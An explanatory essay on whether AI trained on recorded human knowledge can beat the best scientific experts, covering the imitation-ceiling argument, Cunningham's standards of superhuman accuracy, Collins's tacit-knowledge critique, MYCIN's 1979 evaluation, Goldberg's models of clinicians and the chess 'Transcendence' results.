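# Can AI Trained on Recorded Human Knowledge Outperform the Best Experts in Science?

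## What the question asks and why a ceiling seems likely

Most artificial intelligence systems learn from things people have already recorded. A program that reads X-rays learns from images that radiologists labelled, and a chatbot learns from books, web pages and scientific papers. Recorded knowledge of this kind is called codified. Experts also use tacit knowledge, which guides their judgments and actions but which they cannot fully state. Since the medical programs of the 1970s, researchers have asked whether a system that learns from such records could do better science than the best scientists, or whether the records set a limit. Doing better means giving more accurate answers to scientific questions, where an answer might be a diagnosis, the shape of a protein, the outcome of an experiment or a proof. Reading faster or remembering more facts does not count, because computers already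 do both.

### How a language model learns

Much of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers build them in stages, which Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous amount of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Pretraining rewards only this prediction, so the resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce another about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often appear in lists.

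Developers next show the model instructions paired with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and train it to reproduce them. This is imitation learning, and it works much like the earlier training, by raising the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. In one of Verma's runs, token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. Token accuracy measures agreement with the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's mistakes count as correct when the model copies them.

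Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes the moves in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model generates the attempts itself, it can find a high-scoring strategy that no demonstration contained. A lot depends on the scorer. People may compare two answers, or a second network may predict which answer people would prefer. The scorer may also be a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one without relying on its source, such as a program that runs tests on code.

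Verma holds that reinforcement learning removes the limit set by the demonstrator but mostly leaves the limit set by the pretrained model. In the book's experiments, accuracy on the first attempt rose about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell about three points. The model got better at choosing among solutions it could already find. These experiments used small models on a few processors, so they are weak evidence about what the largest laboratories get from far longer training.

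### Three kinds of record

"Recorded human knowledge" covers very different sorts of material. The most obvious is expert judgement, such as diagnoses, ratings, labels and textbook explanations. A system that learns from these learns what experts think, including their mistakes. The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) illustrate the danger in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by imagining machines trained on the human reasoning of earlier periods. A machine trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics.

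Measurements are different because their values come from the world, even though a person writes them down. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law governing its motion. If a model had to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal, training would reward any internal process that worked out how planets move, even though Brahe himself didn't know.

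The formal rules of chess or the axioms of a branch of mathematics fill a few pages, but they determine the truth of endless statements that nobody has written down. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

A single scientific paper can contain opinion in its introduction, measurements in its tables and a proof in its appendix. But the systems that researchers have compared with scientific experts, from the medical advisers of the 1970s to the theorem provers of 2026, differ mainly in which of these types of record they learned from. The type of record also affects how much new experiment and observation a machine needs. Silver and Sutton argue that moving beyond an old way of thinking has always required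 hypotheses, experiments and observation. Kepler's work fits this claim poorly, because he found the elliptical orbits in data that Brahe had already recorded.

### The ceiling argument

Imitation may have a built-in limit. Verma states that copying a demonstrator can at best make a model as good as the demonstrator, and that more demonstrations do not help because they define the limit. The full argument needs one assumption that people usually leave unstated, which is the fourth line here.

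1. What a model learns to match is something people produced.
2. A model that matched it perfectly would be exactly as good as those people.
3. So nothing in the training rewards being better than they are.
4. A model does not gain abilities that its training does not reward.
5. So the model will not outperform the people it learned from.

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says people are often confused about how an agent that merely mimics an expert could outperform that expert. Replies differ in which step of the argument for a ceiling they reject.

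Reinforcement learning with a verifier trains a model toward any answer that passes a check, so the target no longer has to be something people produced. This is only partly true when human raters do the scoring, since people still produce the scores even though they don't write the answers. Silver and Sutton think relying on human scores usually leaves an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover a better strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want rewards that measure consequences, such as the tensile strength of a new material instead of an expert's opinion of the recipe. Automated checks can also fail if they measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

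The Brahe example challenges the same argument without relying on reinforcement learning. People wrote the journal, but it records the motion of Mars, which they did not produce. A model has to track that motion to predict the journal.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the claim that a model that perfectly matched human text would only equal the people who wrote it. He argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by its factors. Writing that line takes one multiplication, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, researchers can write a paper's results section by running the experiment and reporting what happened, while a model has to predict the results. On this view, a perfect predictor of human text would be far more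 capable than the writers, and training keeps rewarding improvement long after the model reaches human level.

Readers of the essay objected that a target beyond human ability does not show that any real network gets near it, and Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will factor products of large primes this way. The same objection applies to the Brahe example, whose notes mention studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A network can predict quite well from rules of thumb, without learning the underlying law. So these replies refute the claim that training stops rewarding progress at human level, but they don't show how far a given system will improve.

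The remaining replies start from the fact that the record has many authors. They need a more exact definition of "better than people."

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards. Let a be the true answer to a question, s the system's answer, and hᵢ the answer of person i out of m people. E[ ] is the average over all questions of interest, and error is the squared distance from the true answer.

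| Standard | Condition | The system's error is no larger than |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | E[(a − s)²] ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | the average of the people's errors |
| Medium | E[(a − s)²] ≤ E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | the error of the people's average answer |
| Strong | E[(a − s)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | the error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | E[(a − s)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | the error of whoever is closest on each question |

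(Cunningham's post prints 1/n for 1/m, and in the last formula puts the minimum inside the square, where it would pick the most negative miss instead of the smallest. The captions make the intended versions clear.)

Suppose two chemists and a system each estimate the melting points of two compounds.

| | Compound A (true value 100 °C) | Compound B (true value 200 °C) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
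| Chemist 1 | 101 | 205 | (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 |
| Chemist 2 | 109 | 201 | (81 + 1) / 2 = 41 |
| Average of the two chemists | 105 | 203 | (25 + 9) / 2 = 17 |
| Closer chemist on each compound | 101 | 201 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| System | 102 | 202 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 |

The system's error is 4. It passes the weak standard because the chemists' errors average 27, the medium standard because their pooled answer has an error of 17, and the strong standard because the better chemist has an error of 13. It fails the super-strong standard, where the error to beat is 1. Anyone who knew which chemist to ask about each compound would get more accurate answers from the chemists than from the system. In science people often know whom to ask, because hard questions go to specialists.

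Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order, since the best individual may do better or worse than the pooled answer. The super-strong standard is not always the hardest to meet either. If one chemist always guesses 3 degrees too high and another always guesses 3 degrees too low, their average is exactly right. A system that is always off by 2 degrees beats both chemists on every question but still loses to their average. The super-strong standard also rewards luck, because among a thousand guessers somebody will land near the truth on almost any question, and nobody can say beforehand who it will be.

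### Five ways an imitator can beat its sources

Cunningham derives five mechanisms by which a system that only learns to predict human answers could still do better than the humans.

- Noise: people give inconsistent answers, and a model that settles on the typical answer cancels much of the scatter. Its error is then smaller than the average person's, an effect that later work on chess turned into a proof.
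- Specialisation: people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the likely answer to each question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects.
- Interpolation: a model that fits many people's answers at once can fill the gaps between them, and sometimes the filled gap is a correct answer that none of them could have given.
- Priors: the model brings different background assumptions to the same data, and may fit a pattern, such as a cycle in astronomical records, that no human reader noticed.
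- Tacit knowledge: people can often recognise a good result without being able to produce one. A model that learns to predict their verdicts can search for the thing that would earn the best verdict.

The arguments from noise and specialisation count against the claim that matching the record means equalling the people in it, because a model that matches a crowd is not matching any one member. The arguments from interpolation and priors count against the unstated assumption that a model can't gain abilities that training doesn't reward. Training rewards the model only for fitting the recorded answers, but as a by-product it can answer unrecorded questions better than anyone.

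Cunningham illustrates interpolation with a small linear model in which an outcome is the sum of three unknown effects, and an experimenter can reverse the sign of any of them. Two experimenters both measure the outcome with nothing reversed and get 12. The first then reverses effect two and gets 8. Reversing an effect lowers the outcome by twice its size, so effect two must be 2. The second reverses only effect three and gets 6, so effect three is 3. Neither experimenter can predict the outcome of reversing both, since each knows only one of the two effects. A model with both experimenters' results can calculate it as 12 − 4 − 6 = 2. The inference depends on the effects simply adding up, which Cunningham assumes but which often doesn't hold in real chemistry or biology.

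It also depends on what the two experimenters chose to write. Cunningham conjectures that if both had filled their notebooks with guesses about every possible combination, the model would have learned the average of their beliefs and done worse than each on that person's own measurements. Specialisation doesn't always help either. Astrologers write the most about astrology, so a model asked about it will answer like an astrologer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses similar categories for the ways imitators beat their sources, and gives conditions for each. Averaging works if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, pooling works if experts mostly stay within their expertise, and combining knowledge requires training data that already contain enough varied examples of combination. The framework leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills, which is a large omission for a question about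 science.

A model's priors might reflect a regularity that no scientist knows about, but the model might still answer questions as a scientist would. Cunningham suggests that "Where will Venus be on June 16?" would draw out the human theory, while an unfinished observation log ("On June 16 Venus was observed to be ...") might draw out the better one. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people through better priors.

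Some evidence suggests that models can learn tacit knowledge. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham doubts that the human writers were trying to produce what the raters preferred. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can extract tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices.

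According to Cunningham, noise and specialisation are enough for AI to meet the weak, medium and strong standards, but meeting the super-strong standard requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence that models trained to imitate humans had outperformed them, but noted that many tests could not have shown this because they treated human answers as correct.

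### Science as something people do together

Some sociologists and philosophers reject the assumption made so far, that science is a set of questions with answers. They see science as a practice of trial, argument and eventual agreement within communities, and they think no store of text contains that practice.

The sociologist Harry Collins came to this view by watching scientists try to copy a new kind of laser, work that began as a master's thesis in 1970. He told Physics Today in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021) that learning science is more like learning a language or a culture than receiving separate bits of information. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a laser with a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and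 their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group mounted it as that group did, upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, and their lasers might work. This kept the connecting lead short, which gave it low inductance. A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was written down only later.

Collins and Thorne generalise from this that new science exists for a while in the talk and shared habits of small groups of experts, so language models, which learn from text, acquire it late. Experts' judgement about what to ignore also comes from this talk and these habits. When Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competent-looking paper attacking their standard detector design, they declined to follow it up for reasons such as the unfamiliar journal, the author's limited record and a style they recognised as fringe.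 Collins (2024), *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues more broadly that knowledge belongs to groups and that individuals acquire it by growing up in them. Collins allows that future models able to handle speech and recognise objects might acquire something equivalent, so the argument is not about machines in general.

Collins and Thorne hold that language models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. A model would refute this claim if it reliably answered such questions before experts had settled them, in a field where experts still disagree about methods. Collins and Thorne exempt what they call hypernormal science, where agreement on procedures is so complete that research becomes puzzle-solving. Their example is molecular biology, and they accept that machines may contribute at its research front. Formal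 mathematics looks like another candidate. The exemption is fair only if someone classifies the field before a machine succeeds in it, because otherwise any success could be dismissed by calling the field hypernormal afterward.

Collins and Thorne's own test is weaker than their theory. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes hiding a car and two goats, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. They set the game after an apocalypse. Every model said to switch, which is the right way to win the car. All ten people whose replies were counted raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, but the researchers had discarded four of the 14 replies, two of them for giving no explanation. "Switch" is also a defensible answer, because the question never says which prize the contestant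 wants. Collins and Thorne also report a result that is hard to reconcile with their thesis. When Collins altered the puzzle so that the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which they call a puzzle. They also predict that models will soon cope with the apocalypse version, because their paper will have added it to the written record. This means that any question of this kind can serve as a test only once.

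Others make a claim that no test score could refute. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), Bender, Bergstrom and West write that science is a social process that "cannot be auto-completed". They see papers as messages that scientists send one another to coordinate a shared search for understanding, an exchange in which a text generator takes no part. Schulz and colleagues reply in the same article that calling these systems models of word patterns leaves out the later training stages, and that working with one is like working with a research assistant who makes mistakes. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella, in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, argues that even AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers won a Nobel Prize, yields no new knowledge on its own and only makes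 existing information more efficient to analyse. Under that definition of knowledge, her argument would hold even if a machine predicted every protein structure correctly. It concerns who counts as a scientist, and is compatible with machines being right more often than the best scientists.

The social view is more convincing about which results matter. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) proposes that a convincing demonstration would be an original prediction of a new and important phenomenon that a laboratory later confirms. The laboratory can settle whether the prediction is true, but the research community judges whether it is important, and the commentary describes that judgement as partly a matter of beauty and fashion. A system can therefore be more accurate than every expert in a field while those experts still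 decide what was worth finding out.

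## MYCIN and statistical models of expert judgement

Doctors and psychologists tested whether a program could match the experts behind it long before anyone trained a neural network on large amounts of text. The best-known attempt was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s. It advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, first of the blood and later meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they need drugs that cover the likely causes without prescribing everything available. MYCIN's builders worked with specialists to write down the specialists' knowledge one rule at a time, whereas later systems learn from data.

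### Rules and certainty factors

The program grew to about 500 if-then rules. In one example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is Bacteroides. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could help identify it, then searched for further rules that could settle any unknown conditions in those rules. If no rule could settle a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

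The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The builders needed such numbers because, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts, the specialists kept saying that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

X + Y(1 − X).

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty and the second closes half of it, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. From about 1977, MYCIN combined conflicting factors by adding them and dividing by one minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.6 and −0.5 give 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

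This arithmetic has known faults. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.1 each combine to give 0.65, and if several of them rest on the same underlying clue, MYCIN counts that clue several times. The factors also mix up how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss. Heckerman and Shortliffe show in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, a similar method with a firm basis in probability theory, overcome many of these limitations.

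The faults mattered surprisingly little for MYCIN's own task. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. When the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1 (and their negatives), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often covers many organisms, so a different list often leads to the same treatment. The result also suggests that most of the useful expertise was in the rules rather than the exact numbers.

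### The evaluation of 1979

Those ten cases come from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult meningitis cases, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. To these prescriptions the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received.

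Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge on each case.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (out of 10) |
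|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, well above the faculty average of 55.5%. But it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which is far too small a margin to show that it was better. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own book, more modestly concludes that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than they disagreed with the Stanford specialists.

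The laboratory eventually identified the organisms, so the second column of numbers doesn't depend on opinion. By that standard, MYCIN tied with three of the faculty specialists and with the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors achieved their score partly by prescribing more drugs. In six of the cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

Expert opinion was also an unreliable measure of MYCIN's performance. In one case of bacterial meningitis, four judges would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. So some of the 35% of ratings that were unfavorable to MYCIN reflect disagreement among the judges, and even a perfect program might have received them.

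A program made of specialists' rules could do as well as specialists partly because it drew on more than one person's memory, as Yu and colleagues point out. MYCIN's builders had added published case series, hundreds of patient records from three hospitals and recommendations too recent for any textbook. MYCIN also checked every relevant rule every time. One patient had tuberculous meningitis, subtly suggested by a headache and other symptoms that had lasted a week before admission. Five of the nine human prescriptions for this patient contained nothing effective against tuberculosis. The table implies that the two highest-rated faculty specialists wrote two of the five, since only five people missed a treatable organism in any case. These specialists surely knew about the disease but did not think of it for this patient.

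### Why hospitals never used it

The builders intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. The program needed expensive computers that hospitals did not have. It covered only a narrow range of infections, yet a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. A doctor who could see which fact mattered had to wait for the program's prompt to enter it. Doctors preferred to telephone a specialist. Funding for the medical side ended after three years, and the medical collaborators were moving on.

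MYCIN was tested only on written case summaries, so nobody knows whether patients would have done better with its advice. This doesn't count against the quality of the advice.

Getting knowledge out of the experts was a more basic problem for expert systems in general, as programs of this kind came to be called. The MYCIN group came to see it as the "critical bottleneck". Experts' first attempts at rules were often too general. They found it much easier to criticise a rule when they saw it give a wrong answer on a particular patient than to state it correctly in the abstract. The group built tools to let doctors enter rules themselves, but still needed programmers as go-betweens for complicated subjects. It also considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. When experts used different concepts,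 the best solution anyone found was to put one person in charge of the whole rule base.

Even the finished rules left a lot out. A rule might link an observation directly to a conclusion and skip the chain of causes in between, which an experienced doctor no longer needed to spell out. Rules good enough to treat patients were therefore not good enough to teach students, contrary to what the group had assumed when it built a tutoring program on them. According to van Melle, however, some experts felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

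### Modelling the judge

Consistency matters a good deal, and psychologists had already found a way to get it without asking experts to explain anything. They fitted a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and used the formula in place of the expert.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only after the fitting, to compare the accuracy of the psychologist and the formula.

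| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best weights for the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model beat the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 72% of the time. The differences were small, but the result is surprising because clinicians believed that reading these profiles meant recognising complicated patterns, which a weighted sum can't represent. Goldberg also cites a 1961 experiment in which a person learned a deliberately non-additive rule. The person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the truth, while a linear model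 of those answers had a correlation of 0.89.

One equation explains most of this:

judgement = policy + noise.

An expert's judgements combine a policy, which is the consistent way the expert uses the evidence, with noise, which is everything that varies from day to day through boredom, fatigue or distraction. Noise has no consistent direction, so a formula fitted to many judgements captures the policy without the noise. This is the first of the five mechanisms Cunningham lists, applied to a single person.

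If the equation were exactly right, an expert's correlation with the truth would equal the model's correlation with the truth multiplied by the correlation between expert and model. In Goldberg's data, the correlation between expert and model averaged about 0.77, so the average psychologist should have scored 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The actual figure was 0.28. The psychologists' departures from their own formulas therefore contained some insight, but not enough to make up for the added noise.

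The equation also shows that the method can't correct a psychologist's mistaken policy, because fitting the formula never compares the policy with the truth. A psychologist who wrongly treats a high score on some scale as a sign of psychosis will produce a formula that makes the same mistake every time. With ideal weights, the same 11 scores reached a correlation of 0.46, while the psychologists' models averaged 0.31. That gap comes from errors in the psychologists' policies, and closing it requires actual diagnoses. Pooling people has a similar limit. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists had already removed most of the noise, and modelling that average slightly lowered the correlation, to 0.33.

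The evidence is less clear on whether a model of an expert can beat the best expert. The best model scored 0.43, against 0.39 for the best psychologist, and it was a model of a psychologist who scored only 0.36. But nobody could have picked out that model without knowing the diagnoses, and the average model did worse than the best psychologist.

These formulas may also not need much expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes even when their weights are far from ideal. Both equal weights and weights copied from a judge work. Some of the success attributed to the judge's captured policy may therefore come from adding up sensible scores the same way each time.

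In all these tasks, the expert and the formula worked from a short list of numbers, such as 11 scores that someone first had to produce for each patient. Cunningham thinks this is why simple formulas could beat clinicians in the 1950s, while computers needed about another 70 years to catch up with experts on many other judgements.

### Language models and tacit knowledge

A linear formula partly gets around the bottleneck because it captures knowledge that the expert never put into words. But it produces only weights, which are of little use to a trainee. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested whether a language model could write the explanation that experts had failed to give, based on what the experts did.

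The researchers had 700 snippets of real conversations from primary-school mathematics tutoring. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. In the new study, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking process from 320 of the snippets, and it produced an eight-step guide.

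The researchers then recruited people with no experience of teaching mathematics and had each reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained across five groups, which received different guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, novices scored an average of 0.84 points below the expert teachers. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews and 0.48 with a guide that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations. With the guide drawn from the experts' behaviour, novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference that was not statistically significant, and about half a point above novices who used the interview guide.

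Nearly all of that advantage was in caring (0.82 points), and the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. The new guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Experts may well do this without thinking to mention it, which would make it a genuine but modest piece of tacit knowledge.

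In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and the results were somewhat better. Its replies using the behaviour-based guide scored 0.68 points higher than those of the expert teachers. General tutoring tips from college websites did about as well overall, but the behaviour-based guide beat them on usefulness by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the model had learned something specific to mathematics. With only one to three example conversations, its replies scored near or below the experts'. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not benefit.

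The scores are the main weakness. GPT-4o graded replies that it had written or that were based on guides it had written, although a model from another company gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether the pupils learned more. A guide drawn from experts' behaviour can pass on their mistaken habits along with their good ones, as Goldberg's formulas did, and a grader that favours the same habits would not detect the mistakes.

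## Chess and Go programs that learned from human games

A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. Researchers who train a program on human games can therefore test whether it outplays the people it learned from, without relying on a grader who might share those people's habits. Rating systems also put people and programs on the same scale.

### Models trained on weak chess players

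*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on games from Lichess, a free chess website that recorded about a billion games in ten months of 2023. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training text included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and training never rewarded the models for winning.

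The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated 1000 or below, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Lichess gives every newcomer a rating of 1500, so none of these players were strong. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its lower levels, which the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

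The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage in the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. On this scale, a player should score about 93% against someone rated 450 points lower, so the 1000 model was far better than anyone whose games it was trained on. The model limited to 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from.

These ratings depended on a setting called temperature. The program running a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model has assigned. Temperature, written τ, adjusts the probabilities before the pick. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.67, and at τ =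 0.1 it rises to 0.998. As τ approaches 0, the program always plays the likeliest move. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Low temperature helps because weak players often play sensibly and then make a terrible mistake. Different players make different mistakes, so the model gives each mistake a small probability and the sensible move a larger one. At τ = 1 the model makes mistakes about as often as the players did. Near τ = 0 it plays the most popular move every time, as if the players had voted.

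To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the 1000 model had played near τ = 0 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives at τ = 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was concentrated in a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders. The model still agreed with Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

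### The definition and four propositions

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model that scores higher than every expert it learned from. Their definition starts with k experts. In position x, expert i plays move y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each move earns a reward, for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, and R(fᵢ) is the expert's average reward over the test positions. The theory assumes that all the experts face the same positions and contribute equally to the data, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model m then learns the average of the experts:

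m(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

If R(m, τ) is the model's average reward at temperature τ, transcendence means

R(m, τ) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

The right-hand side is the best single expert's score, so this is Cunningham's strong standard with rewards instead of errors.

1. Transcendence is impossible at temperature 1. The model's score there is R(m, 1) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ), and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.
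2. Transcendence occurs at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, always playing the likeliest move beats the best expert, that is, if R(m, 0) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ).
3. A model can outperform a single expert who is right but careless. Suppose the expert picks at random from n moves with probability ρ and otherwise plays perfectly, so that f(y|x) = ρ/n + (1 − ρ)f*(y|x), where f* is perfect play. The best move is still the likeliest, so at low temperature the model plays perfectly.
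4. A model can outperform a group of specialists. If each expert plays perfectly on a different set of positions and at random elsewhere, and the test includes positions from at least two of the sets, a low enough temperature gives transcendence.

The first proposition confirms that the ceiling argument holds for a model that reproduces its sources faithfully, including their mistakes. The others show that a small change is enough to exceed that ceiling, without retraining the model or telling it which moves are good. Goldberg's formulas for clinical psychologists similarly benefited from consistency.

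### Three experts and four moves

A small example shows how the fourth proposition works. Three experts play positions that each have four legal moves. The best move earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Each expert always finds the best move in a different third of the positions and picks at random in the rest, with a 1/4 chance of success. Each expert therefore scores (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 0.5 on average.

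In any position, one expert knows the best move and plays it, while the other two guess at random among the four possible moves. The model's probability for the best move is again (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2, and each of the other three moves gets (0 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/6.

| Player | Expert 1's positions | Expert 2's positions | Expert 3's positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
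| Expert 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Expert 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model at τ = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Model near τ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose experts 2 and 3 stop guessing in expert 1's positions because both have learned the same bad move from the same book. In those positions the bad move has a probability of 2/3 and the best move 1/3, so at low temperature the model always plays the bad move. Its average score falls to 2/3, which still beats expert 1's 0.5, but it now fails in every position that only expert 1 understood. If the two non-specialists also agree on a bad move in the other positions, each expert scores 1/3 and the model scores 0.

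Lowering the temperature then reduces the model's score, which would have been 1/3 at τ = 1. The two experts don't have to be certain. If each plays the bad move with probability q and spreads the rest evenly over the other three moves, the bad move wins the vote once q exceeds 5/8.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem in science than in beginners' chess. Beginners make many unrelated mistakes, while scientists read the same textbooks and train in the same laboratories. When most of a field believes a mistaken theory, a model that gives the most popular answer will repeat the mistake every time.

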